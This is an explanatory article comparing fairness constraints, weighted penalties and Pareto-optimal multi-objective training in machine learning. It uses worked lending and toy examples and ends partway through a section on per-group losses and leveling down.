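# Pareto Optimality and Multi-Objective Gradient Descent as an Alternative to Fairness Constraints in Machine Learning

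## What do a fairness constraint and a Pareto-optimal trade-off mean?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether predictive models treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to correct the models that do. Banks, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Developers train them on records of past cases, normally aiming only to predict as accurately as possible. The most accurate model may reject people from one group far more often than people from another, and narrowing that difference often makes the model less accurate.

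Developers have two main ways to handle the conflict during training. They can set a limit on unfairness, called a fairness constraint, and search for the most accurate model that stays within it. Or they can treat accuracy and fairness as two objectives and search for models that cannot improve on one without getting worse on the other. Economists and engineers call such models Pareto optimal.

### A loan model and two definitions of fairness

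*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) introduces the general problem with a bank that must decide whether to lend before it knows whether the applicant will repay. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. Let a be the applicant's group, 0 or 1, on a sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity. The model turns the applicant's other details into a score, and the bank lends if the score is above a threshold. The prediction ŷ is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. This task is called binary classification because it has only two possible answers. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its parameters θ, to minimize the loss, which is the average prediction error over past applicants.

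Leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs does not make the model fair. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it because other inputs, such as a postcode, can reveal a person's group. Researchers therefore measure fairness on the model's outputs, and two measures recur throughout the literature.

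Demographic parity is the requirement that each group receives loans at the same rate. The distance from it is the demographic parity gap:

gap(DP) = | P(ŷ = 1 given a = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 given a = 1) |

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and his co-authors introduced, compares only the people who merit a loan. Those who would repay should have the same chance of getting one in either group:

gap(EO) = | P(ŷ = 1 given y = 1, a = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 given y = 1, a = 1) |

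A hypothetical lending example shows how demographic parity and equal opportunity differ. Group 0 has 600 applicants, of whom 400 would repay, and group 1 has 400 applicants, of whom 200 would repay. The model accepts 360 people from group 0, including 320 repayers, and 160 people from group 1, including 140 repayers. The acceptance rates are 60% and 40%, so the demographic parity gap is 0.20. Among repayers the rates are 80% and 70%, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.10. The model is right about 800 of the 1,000 applicants. A perfect model would lend only to repayers and to all of them. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but it would accept 67% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, so it would still violate demographic parity.

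That last point is one of two objections that Hardt and colleagues raise against demographic parity. The other is that a bank can satisfy it by approving the same percentage of each group while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. In favor of demographic parity, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) argue in *Fairness Constraints* that it suits situations where the past decisions used for training were biased against a group, because a "correct" prediction is then one that matches a biased decision. When the data reliably show who deserved what, they concede that unequal outcomes may have a legitimate explanation and that demographic parity can mislead.

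Either gap can serve as the unfairness score, which is zero at best and grows as the model treats the groups more differently. Other scores are possible, such as the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports a rule of thumb that the lower acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The invented bank's rates are 40% and 60%, so its ratio is 67%, which is below that threshold.

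### Why training needs a substitute for the gap

Most modern models learn by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes that describes how a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly, and the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step downhill. The gaps above depend only on how many people fall on each side of the threshold. A very small change in the parameters usually moves nobody across, so the slope is exactly zero and the algorithm has no direction to follow. When somebody does cross, the gap jumps. In the example, one extra acceptance in group 1 changes that group's rate by 0.0025. Zafar and colleagues point out this flatness for the ratio rule, and add that the rule is non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a point that is not the lowest.

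The share of wrong predictions has the same defect, so developers have long trained on a surrogate, a smooth replacement for a measure that gradient descent cannot optimize directly. A common surrogate for the share of wrong predictions is the logistic loss. For a threshold at zero, it equals log(1 + exp(−s)) for a repayer with score s and log(1 + exp(s)) for a defaulter. Training for fairness also requires a surrogate.

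One surrogate uses the covariance between group membership and score, a measure of whether the two rise and fall together. Zafar and his co-authors proposed the covariance itself. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, square it to get an objective that is never negative:

U(θ) = [ (1/N) Σ (aⱼ − ā) s(xⱼ) ]²

N is the number of past applicants, xⱼ holds the details of applicant j, and ā is the share of applicants in group 1. The bracketed expression equals ā(1 − ā) times the difference between the two groups' average scores. For a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the applicant's details, U is smooth and convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum.

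The algebra also shows a weakness of the surrogate, which is that equal average scores do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. If four applicants in group 0 score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group 1 score −1, −1, −1 and 3, both averages are zero and so is the surrogate, yet the bank accepts three applicants from group 0 and one from group 1. Liu and Vicente acknowledge that zero covariance is necessary but not sufficient for independence between group and prediction. In their tests on census income data, the surrogate and the real gap did rise together. A version for equal opportunity did less well on records of criminal defendants. The most accurate model there wrongly predicted that 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, against 17.5% of the white ones. At zero covariance the figures were 28% and 23%, and Liu and Vicente attribute the remaining gap to a shortage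 of data.

Another surrogate compares losses. Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, translate equal opportunity into the demand that the model's average loss on people who merit a positive prediction be the same in each group. Writing L₀⁺ and L₁⁺ for those two averages, one form of their score is

U(θ) = ½ (L₀⁺(θ) − L₁⁺(θ))²

This works for any model that gradient descent can train, and it extends to more than two groups by giving each pair of groups its own score. The number of objectives then grows quickly. Five groups make ten pairs, so there are eleven objectives including the overall loss. The squared difference is also an imperfect proxy, because two groups can have the same average loss even when the bank rejects good applicants in only one of them. For example, the repayers in one group might all score slightly above the threshold,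 while in the other group most score far above it and a few fall well below.

### Three ways to state the training problem

Once there is a loss L(θ) and an unfairness score U(θ), there are three standard ways to combine them.

| Formulation | Training problem | What the developer chooses first | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint | minimise L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ ε | the limit ε | one model |
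| Weighted sum | minimise L(θ) + λ U(θ) | the weight λ | one model |
| Vector objective | minimise (L(θ), U(θ)) | only the two measures | a set of models |

In the constrained version, unfairness must stay within a set limit, and reducing it further does not in itself improve the objective. Zafar and colleagues used this form, keeping the covariance between −c and c. They also used the reverse, minimising the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of the best achievable. They meant the reversed version for employers who can justify some disparity by business necessity but must then keep it as small as possible.

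The weighted sum sets a fixed rate for trading unfairness against loss, instead of a limit on unfairness. With λ = 0.5, a reduction of 0.02 in the unfairness score offsets an increase of 0.01 in the loss, whatever the model's current loss and unfairness. Many authors call the second term a penalty. In both approaches, the value of ε or λ chosen before training fixes the compromise. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) observes that the trained model fits only that value, so a change of policy usually means training again. Its example is a company whose regulator tightens guidelines a few months after the company deploys a large language model.

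The third formulation relies on dominance to define "minimise", which has no obvious meaning for a pair of numbers. For example, a loss of 0.3 with unfairness of 0.1 is neither more nor less than a loss of 0.2 with unfairness of 0.2.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model dominates it. Here are five invented loan models, scored on accuracy (higher is better), which stands in for the loss, and on the demographic parity gap (lower is better).

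| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.18 | Pareto optimal |
| B | 0.84 | 0.09 | Pareto optimal |
| C | 0.82 | 0.11 | dominated by B |
| D | 0.79 | 0.02 | Pareto optimal |
| E | 0.79 | 0.05 | dominated by D, but weakly Pareto optimal |

Model B is both more accurate and fairer than model C, so there is no reason to choose C. Switching between any two of models A, B and D improves the value in one column and worsens the value in the other. Their pairs of values, (0.86, 0.18), (0.84, 0.09) and (0.79, 0.02), make up the Pareto front. With a continuous range of models, the front is usually a curve.

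Model E is not Pareto optimal, because model D has the same accuracy and a smaller gap. E is still weakly Pareto optimal, because no model in the table is strictly better on both accuracy and gap. Wei and Niethammer (2021) stress this distinction in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* because some optimisation methods guarantee only weak Pareto optimality. A bank that uses such a method could end up with E, which has a wider gap than its accuracy requires.

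Dominance can matter in court because, as Wilms and Heitz note, a discrimination case can depend on whether the decision-maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality, and decision-makers have a legal duty to look for such less discriminatory alternatives. A bank using model C or E would struggle to defend its choice if anyone knew about B and D. But whether a model is Pareto optimal depends on which models count as available. Wilms and Heitz point out that most earlier work mapped the front for one family of models, such as neural networks or logistic regression. A model on that front may still be dominated by one from outside the family. Pareto optimality also depends on the measures chosen, so a model that is Pareto optimal for the loss and a surrogate need not be Pareto optimal for accuracy and the real gap.

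A Pareto-optimal model is not necessarily fair. Model A has by far the largest gap in the table, but it is on the front because no other model is as accurate. At the opposite extreme, Wei and Niethammer remark that a model that decides entirely at random counts as perfectly fair on almost every measure. Someone still has to choose among the models that remain after the dominated ones are removed.

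Supporters of the vector form want whoever chooses the trade-off to see the options first. Liu and Vicente complain that putting fairness into a constraint or a penalty "ultimately limits the information given to decision-makers", who must state how much unfairness they will accept before they know how much accuracy they would lose by accepting less. Of the five models, a bank that sets ε = 0.10 gets B, the most accurate one within the limit. The bank does not find out that halving the gap from A's level lowered accuracy by only two points, or that giving up five more points would nearly eliminate the gap. With the error rate as the loss, a weight of λ = 0.5 on the gap also selects B and leaves the bank without the same information.

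It is not entirely clear who first proposed the vector form for fairness. Liu and Vicente were early, and Wei and Niethammer describe their work as apparently the first in the field to argue for Pareto optimality. But Kamani and colleagues, who call their version "Pareto efficient fairness", note that an earlier paper had used that phrase for a particular fairness measure. Zafar's group had also observed earlier that its convex constrained problem yields Pareto-optimal compromises between loss and covariance.

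The complaint about information applies less to a developer who solves the constrained problem for many values of ε and plots the results than to one who picks a single ε. Liu and Vicente solved it for many values to produce a baseline for comparison. A developer can also trace trade-offs by varying the weights in a weighted sum. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) states the problem in vector form, then solves it this way, moving a fairness weight from 0, where only the decision-maker's loss counts, to 1, where only fairness does. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) presents the front as the set of efficient policies from which a decision-maker or social planner selects. The vector form therefore defines the solutions the developer wants without specifying an algorithm for finding them.

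### A toy problem with a curved front

A problem with one parameter makes the front easy to compute by hand. Let x be the parameter, and take

f1(x) = 1 − exp(−(x − 1)²) as the loss,

f2(x) = 1 − exp(−(x + 1)²) as the unfairness score.

Each function is a smooth dip with a minimum value of 0, and each levels off towards 1 far from its dip. The loss is lowest at x = 1 and the unfairness at x = −1. This is the one-parameter case of a problem that *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) used, with any number of parameters, to compare optimisation methods.

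| x | Loss f1 | Unfairness f2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.632 | 1.000 | dominated by x = 1 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.982 | Pareto optimal, lowest loss |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.895 | Pareto optimal |
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 | Pareto optimal |
| −0.5 | 0.895 | 0.221 | Pareto optimal |
| −1 | 0.982 | 0.000 | Pareto optimal, lowest unfairness |

To the right of x = 1, moving left lowers both functions, so x = 1 has lower loss and lower unfairness than any point there. To the left of x = −1, moving right lowers both. Between these two points, moving right reduces the loss but raises the unfairness, and moving left does the reverse. The Pareto-optimal points are therefore exactly those with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

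With loss on one axis and unfairness on the other, the ideal model would sit at the origin. A straight line between the two ends of the front, (0, 0.982) and (0.982, 0), has its midpoint at (0.491, 0.491). The even compromise that the model can reach, at x = 0, is (0.632, 0.632), which has both higher loss and more unfairness. The front bulges away from the origin, and for x between about −0.9 and 0.9 it lies beyond the line. Lin and colleagues chose this problem because weighted sums with fixed weights handle such a bulge badly.

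Real fronts do not always have this shape. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) relies on a proof that the front over all possible classifiers is convex, with no outward bulge. A developer who trains one kind of model on smooth surrogates searches a much smaller set of classifiers, so the proof does not guarantee that the resulting front is convex.

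## Do constraints and weighted sums miss Pareto-optimal models?

Kamani and colleagues justify their multi-objective method partly by arguing that constrained training returns a model that "might not be a Pareto optimal solution". If they are right, a bank that caps its unfairness score could end up with a model that another model beats on both accuracy and fairness. They make the same objection to scalarisation in general, meaning any method that turns several objectives into a single-objective problem. This includes both fairness constraints and weighted sums, but the objection is much more damaging to weighted sums.

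### What exact solutions of the constrained problem guarantee

Textbooks on multi-objective optimisation call the constrained form the ε-constraint method, and Liu and Vicente point out that Zafar's training problem is essentially an instance of it. Let θ* be an exact (global) solution, meaning that no available model with U(θ) ≤ ε has a lower loss. The three classical results that follow do not require the loss or the unfairness score to be smooth or convex.

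Every exact solution θ* is weakly Pareto optimal. Suppose another model θ′ had both a strictly lower loss and a strictly lower unfairness score than θ*. Then U(θ′) < U(θ*) ≤ ε, so θ′ would also satisfy the limit. That is impossible, because θ* has the lowest loss of any model within the limit.

If the exact solution θ* is unique, it is Pareto optimal. A model θ′ that dominated θ* would have U(θ′) ≤ U(θ*) ≤ ε and L(θ′) ≤ L(θ*), so it would be a second solution. Neural networks usually have many parameter settings that produce the same predictions, but this doesn't affect the result, which only requires all the exact solutions to have the same unfairness score.

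Conversely, every Pareto-optimal model θ* solves the constrained problem when the limit ε is set to its own unfairness score, U(θ*). If it did not, some other model would have a lower loss and an unfairness score no higher than U(θ*), and would dominate θ*. A developer who could solve the problem exactly for every ε would therefore miss nothing on the front.

When solved exactly, a constrained problem can return a dominated model only if several models tie for the lowest loss within the limit. In the loan example, models D and E tie at ε = 0.05, and a solver may return E, which D dominates. A second optimisation fixes this by minimising U among the models whose loss is no higher than the one just found. Any model that dominated the result would have either a lower loss within the limit, which the first optimisation rules out, or the same loss with less unfairness, which the second rules out.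 The reversed problem of Zafar and colleagues, which minimises the covariance while capping the loss, can serve as the second optimisation.

### Local solutions are Pareto stationary

Nobody can expect an exact solution when training a neural network. A more realistic target is a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at every local solution of a smooth constrained problem, apart from some degenerate cases. Writing h(θ) = U(θ) − ε, the conditions are

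∇L(θ) + μ∇h(θ) = 0, with μ ≥ 0, h(θ) ≤ 0 and μh(θ) = 0.

The number μ is a Lagrange multiplier. It measures how fast the lowest achievable loss would fall if the developer loosened the limit slightly, and it is zero when the limit does not bind. Since ε is a constant, ∇h is the same as ∇U. Dividing by 1 + μ gives

[1/(1 + μ)] ∇L(θ) + [μ/(1 + μ)] ∇U(θ) = 0.

The two weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so a weighted average of the gradients is zero. The point is Pareto-stationary by definition, meaning no small step lowers both objectives at first order. In the toy problem with two dips, the slopes of f1 and f2 at x = 0 are −0.736 and +0.736. Under the limit f2 ≤ 0.632, the multiplier at that point is 1, so each weight is ½.

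Kamani and colleagues derive the same stationarity condition for their method and acknowledge that it is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality when some objectives are non-convex. So the two approaches have the same kind of local guarantee. Conversely, a Pareto-stationary point with a positive weight α on the gradient of the loss is a KKT point for the limit ε = U(θ), with μ = (1 − α)/α.

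The exception is a point where all the weight falls on the unfairness score, U. The multi-objective guarantee can be the weaker one there. If U is Liu and Vicente's squared covariance, its gradient is zero wherever the covariance is zero, so every model with zero covariance is Pareto stationary, however inaccurate it is. This includes a model that gives every applicant the same score. Zafar's version limits the covariance without squaring it, and when the limit is zero, its KKT conditions still require the lowest loss among the zero-covariance models.

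### Where the complaint holds

Solvers often stop short of a solution. Liu and Vicente ran Zafar's method for a series of evenly spaced limits, using a standard solver, sequential least-squares programming. The problem was convex, so the solver could not get stuck at an inferior local solution. Even so, 70–80% of the final points were dominated, and Liu and Vicente discarded them before comparing methods. Exact solutions would not have produced so many dominated points, so many runs probably ended slightly off the optimum. Discarding the dominated points does not recover the models that the solver should have found.

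Without convexity, a solver that runs to completion can still return a dominated model. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and the solver can stop at one where the KKT conditions hold even though another model has both a lower loss and less unfairness. Zafar and colleagues faced a similar risk when they extended their framework to further definitions of fairness, some of which lead to constraints that mix convex and concave functions. Well-known methods handle these convex-concave constraints efficiently but do not guarantee a global solution.

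A solver that runs out of time may also stop at a model that breaks the limit and isn't even Pareto stationary. Kamani's method has an advantage here because each step, if small enough, raises none of the objectives. Stopping it early therefore leaves a model no worse than the starting point on any of them.

Limits that do not bind cause a milder problem. In the loan example, every ε of 0.18 or more yields model A, the most accurate one. A is Pareto optimal, but if several models had tied for the lowest loss, the solver could have met the limit with one that was not the fairest of them, and so not Pareto optimal.

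Equality constraints can exclude better models. Suppose a developer of the toy model requires f2 to equal 0.99 exactly. Only x ≈ 1.146 and x ≈ −3.146 satisfy this, and the solver returns x ≈ 1.146, where the loss is 0.021. But x = 1 is better on both objectives, with zero loss and an unfairness score of 0.982, and the solver would have returned it under the ordinary limit f2 ≤ 0.99. With an equality constraint, the multiplier can be negative. When it is, the two gradients point the same way, and a single step could reduce both objectives. A rule that fixes the ratio of two groups' acceptance rates at exactly 80% can have this problem, but exact parity, U = 0, does not, because the score cannot go below zero.

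Finally, the complaint can hold because a surrogate measures the real gap inaccurately. Kamani and colleagues criticise FERM, a constrained method from 2018, for relaxing its constraint, and say their own framework needs no such relaxation. But their comparison of group losses is also a surrogate, so their method has a version of the same problem.

### How three constrained methods work

Zafar and colleagues keep the problem easy to solve by using classifiers with linear scores, which make the covariance linear in θ. Keeping the covariance between −c and c then adds two linear inequalities to a convex problem, and a second sensitive attribute adds two more. They note that an equivalent form of the problem moves the constraints into the objective, weighted by Lagrange multipliers. In this convex setting, constraints and weighted sums therefore lead to the same models. Another version limits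 the loss on each person separately. A bank could use it to narrow the gap without turning down anyone the unconstrained model accepted.

*Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) introduces FERM, which is based on equal opportunity. FERM minimises the loss subject to |L₀⁺ − L₁⁺| ≤ ε, where L₀⁺ and L₁⁺ are the average losses on each group's repayers. If the loss is 1 for a refused repayer and 0 for an accepted one, the constraint limits the equal opportunity gap itself. The problem is then neither smooth nor convex, so Donini and colleagues use the hinge loss as a convex surrogate for the error count in the objective, and a linear loss in the constraint. The linear loss is (1 − s)/2 for a repayer with score s, so the constraint limits half the difference in average score between the two groups' repayers.

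They also bound the harm that the linear loss can do:

real gap ≤ surrogate gap + Δ.

Δ is half the sum of the absolute values of two averages. Each is the average of sign(s) − s over one group's repayers, where sign(s) is 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a refusal. Suppose four repayers in group 0 all score 0.5, and four in group 1 score 1, 1, 1 and −1. Both groups' average scores are 0.5, so the surrogate gap is zero. The bank accepts all the repayers in group 0 and three out of four in group 1, so the real gap is 0.25. The average of sign(s) − s is 0.5 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, so Δ is also 0.25 and the bound is exact in this case. A developer can calculate Δ from the training data to check how far the surrogate gap might be from the real one.

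Let u be the average feature vector of repayers in group 0 minus that of repayers in group 1. When ε = 0, the linear constraint requires the model's weights to be perpendicular to u. For a linear model, the developer can meet this requirement by adjusting the data first and then training as usual.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrain the actual acceptance rates instead of a surrogate. They treat training as a game between one player who chooses a classifier and another who sets a multiplier for each fairness constraint. For demographic parity, a round works like this:

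1. The multipliers set the costs of each decision. A wrong decision costs 1 as usual. Accepting someone from a group with too high an acceptance rate costs extra, and accepting someone from a group with too low a rate earns a discount.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm trains the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. The multipliers rise for the constraints that this classifier breaks and fall for those it satisfies with room to spare, under a cap B on their total.

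The result is a randomised classifier, which draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant and uses that classifier's decision.

The game stops when neither player could gain more than ν by changing their choice. The lottery's training error is then at most 2ν above the lowest error achievable by any lottery within the limit, and the lottery exceeds the limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.01 and B = 100, these margins are 0.02 and about 0.01. Each round trains a new classifier, and for these settings, with two groups and demographic parity, Agarwal and colleagues' upper bound on the number of rounds is about 2.6 billion. The algorithm can stop earlier because it tracks its distance from equilibrium and ends once that distance is at most ν.

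Kamani and colleagues object that the method is computationally demanding and that its classifiers need not lie on the Pareto front. The classifiers can miss the front, but only by the margins above, provided that the learning algorithm finds the optimal classifier in each round. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which do not guarantee this. Even so, in their experiments with limits from 0.001 to 0.1, the randomized classifiers stayed close to the front on the training data.

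### What a lottery does to the front

Choosing randomly between models can improve the available trade-offs. If the bank in the loan example requires a gap of at most 0.05, the best single model is D, with an accuracy of 0.79. But the bank could use model B for three applicants in seven, chosen at random, and model D for the rest. The accuracy would be 3/7 × 0.84 + 4/7 × 0.79, or about 0.811. The gap would be 3/7 × 0.09 + 4/7 × 0.02 = 0.05 if both models favour the same group, and smaller if they do not.

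Lotteries also remove any outward bulge in the front, because a lottery between two models does at least as well as the straight line between them. If the toy problem's measures averaged across a lottery, tossing a coin between x = 1 and x = −1 would give 0.491 on both measures, lower than the 0.632 at x = 0.

The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different answers. For developers who want a single classifier, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of fixed multipliers and keeping the classifier with the preferred trade-off. For demographic parity, the grid has one dimension with two groups and three with four groups. Equalised odds, which extends equal opportunity to people who do not merit a positive prediction, needs six dimensions with four groups. Agarwal and colleagues think both four-group searches take too much computation. Fixing the multipliers also turns the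 method into a weighted sum, so it can find only the models that weighted sums can find.

### Why weighted sums miss part of the front

A model that minimises a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a smaller sum. But some Pareto-optimal models may not minimise the sum for any weights.

On a graph with loss on one axis and unfairness on the other, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its slope. Minimising the sum means moving the line towards the origin until it just touches the set of achievable points. If the front curves towards the origin, the line can stop at any point on the front, depending on the weights. Where the front bulges away from the origin, the line moves past the bulge and stops at a point to one side, so minimising the sum never selects a point on the bulge.

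The toy problem has a large bulge. These are the solutions for a few weights:

| Weight on loss | Weight on unfairness | Solution x | Loss f1 | Unfairness f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.973 | 0.980 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.957 or 0.957 | 0.978 or 0.002 | 0.002 or 0.978 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.973 | 0.001 | 0.980 |

The Pareto-optimal points run from x = −1 to x = 1, but no weights produce an x between about −0.957 and 0.957, so weighted sums reach only about 4% of the Pareto-optimal range. A developer looking for a compromise would see the model jump from almost no unfairness to almost no loss as the weight on the loss passed 0.5.

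The even compromise at x = 0 shows why tuning cannot help. It is Pareto stationary with weights of ½ and ½, so the equal-weight sum is flat there. But the sum is 1.264 at x = 0 and 0.980 at x = ±0.957, so x = 0 is a local maximum and gradient descent on the sum moves away from it. The constrained problem does have its solution at x = 0, because the limit f2 ≤ 0.632 allows x from −2 to 0 and the loss falls all the way across that interval.

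This failure cannot happen when both objectives are convex. If you average the parameters of any two models on the front, convexity ensures that the new model's loss is no higher than the average of their losses, and the same holds for the unfairness score. The new model therefore lies on or below the straight line between the two, so the front cannot bulge above that line. Liu and Vicente's logistic loss and squared covariance are both convex for linear models. Neural networks generally do not give convex objectives, and the squared difference between group losses that Kamani and colleagues use can be non-convex even for a linear model. In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that in the worst case, varying the weights yields only models optimised for a single objective, which is close to what happens in the toy problem.

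### The Chebyshev alternative

Wei and Niethammer argue that a good scalarisation should have two properties. Its solutions should be at least weakly Pareto optimal, and some choice of weights should recover every Pareto-optimal model. Weighted sums have only the former, so Wei and Niethammer recommend Chebyshev scalarisation, which has both. It minimises the larger of the two weighted objectives instead of their sum:

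minimise max{ λ₁(L(θ) − L_min), λ₂(U(θ) − U_min) }

L_min and U_min are the lowest values each objective can reach on its own. A developer can recover a given Pareto-optimal model θ* by setting each objective's weight to 1 divided by θ*'s excess over that objective's minimum. Both terms then equal 1 at θ*, so a model with a smaller maximum would have to be strictly better than θ* on both objectives, which is impossible. At each end of the front, one excess is zero, so the developer gives the other objective zero weight instead.

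With equal weights, the solution to the toy problem is x = 0, as it was under the constraint. Moving right along the front from there raises f2 above 0.632, and moving left raises f1 above 0.632, so the larger of the two is smallest at x = 0. To get x = 0.5, where the loss is 0.221 and the unfairness 0.895, the developer would weight the loss about four times as heavily as the unfairness.

Wei and Niethammer caution that a Chebyshev solution may be only weakly Pareto optimal. The loan models illustrate this if the loss is the error rate and the gap gets twice the weight of the error. Model D's error is 0.07 above the minimum and its gap is at the minimum, so its larger term is 0.07. Model E has the same error, but its gap is 0.03 above the minimum, which doubles to 0.06. Its larger term is also 0.07, so E ties with D even though E's gap is larger.

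Wei and Niethammer also say that the Chebyshev problem takes no more computation than a weighted sum. That is fair for a single step, but plain gradient descent tends to zigzag across the kink in the objective where the two terms are equal, and on a continuous front the solution is usually exactly at that kink. The developer also needs L_min and U_min, which they estimate by first training for each objective alone.

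Their case against existing methods goes too far in one respect. They treat most fairness methods applied during training, including Zafar's and Agarwal's, as equivalent to weighted sums, and conclude that these methods must miss the same models. Zafar's constrained problem is equivalent to a weighted sum because it is convex, but the front is then also convex, so weighted sums miss nothing. For non-convex problems the equivalence doesn't hold, and the constrained form can find models on the non-convex part of the front.

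### The case for constraints over penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) use this difference to argue more generally that developers of deep learning systems should stop using fixed penalties, which are weighted sums, for non-negotiable requirements.

They begin with the failure on bulging fronts, using an even simpler example. Minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below ε, gives x = arcsin(ε). But the weighted sum cos(x) + c·sin(x) is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an end. A coefficient c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and one above 1 gives x = 0, where sin(x) is much further below the limit than necessary. A developer cannot find out in advance whether a real problem behaves like this, because checking the shape of the front near the limit requires solving the constrained problem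 first.

They also argue that tuning a penalty coefficient takes a lot of computation, even when a suitable one exists. The loss and the unfairness score may have different units, and the coefficient doesn't directly indicate how unfair the resulting model will be. In one experiment, it took seven complete training runs to find a coefficient that set half of a neural network's parameters to zero, to within one percentage point.

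The alternative that they demonstrate is the Lagrangian method, which treats the coefficient as a multiplier and adjusts it during training:

new μ = max{0, μ + η(U(θ) − ε)}

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while it is within the limit. Between these updates, the model takes an ordinary gradient step on L + μU. Setting η to zero recovers the fixed penalty.

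Ramirez and colleagues compared penalties with a Lagrangian method on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the Lagrangian method. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, but none of the coefficients did. The Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. In two timing tests, the Lagrangian method took about 5% and 2% longer per run.

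Their remaining argument is that constraints make developers more accountable. A limit of 0.05 on the gap is a public standard that a model either meets or fails, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly describes the balance struck by a penalised model as opaque, but accepts that hard constraints are more difficult to optimise. The argument is about good practice more than mathematics, because a developer who trains with a penalty can still measure and publish the gap.

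*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that, on the CelebA face images, a vision transformer was 90.7% accurate with a layer that enforces the fairness constraint and 52.2% accurate when trained with a penalty instead. On another dataset, FairFace, five different networks trained with a penalty all scored exactly 55.1%, which suggests that they gave the same answer for every image. These results probably reflect how hard penalties are to tune more than the best accuracy a penalty could achieve.

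One objection Ramirez and colleagues raise to their own position is that constrained training can be unstable. On the cosine example, the plain Lagrangian method never converges, because for any fixed multiplier the solution is a peak rather than a valley, as at x = 0 on the toy problem. Damping the multiplier's updates fixes this but adds another setting to tune. They reply that the remedy is better constrained methods, and that using a penalty instead only moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient.

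Another objection is that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new people. Defenders of constraints answer that penalties have the same problem. Constrained methods do at least come with estimates of how far the model might exceed the limit. The bounds of Donini and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people in each group who count towards the fairness measure, so the limit is hardest to ensure for small groups.

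The most important objection for the vector form is that a penalty may describe the problem better than a constraint when there is no natural threshold. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, saying that a penalty or a multi-objective formulation may be more appropriate when a quantity is a soft preference or one objective among several. Their argument therefore counts against fixed weights but does not settle whether fairness should be a limit or an objective.

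## Should the objectives be accuracy and unfairness, or the loss of each group?

The formulations so far use the average loss and an unfairness score as objectives. Some researchers instead use the average loss within each group as a separate objective. A model is then Pareto optimal if every change that lowers one group's loss raises another's. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that fairness researchers use "Pareto efficiency" in both senses. One model can be a Pareto improvement over another in one sense but not in the other.

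Suppose there are two groups of equal size, the loss is the error rate, and the gap is the difference between the groups' error rates.

| Model | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 points |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| C | 30% | 8% | 19% | 22 points |

The Pareto front for average error and gap and the front for group errors each include a model that the other excludes. On average error and gap, neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the lower average error but B has the smaller gap. On group errors, A dominates B, since group 0 does better under A and group 1 does no worse. A dominates C on average error and gap, but C is Pareto optimal on group errors because no other model is as accurate for group 1.

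### When a penalty rewards errors

A little algebra shows when training for a small gap will lead to a model like B. Let L_high be the larger of the two group losses and L_low the smaller. For groups of equal size, a weighted sum of the average loss and the gap is

average + λ · gap = (½ + λ) L_high + (½ − λ) L_low

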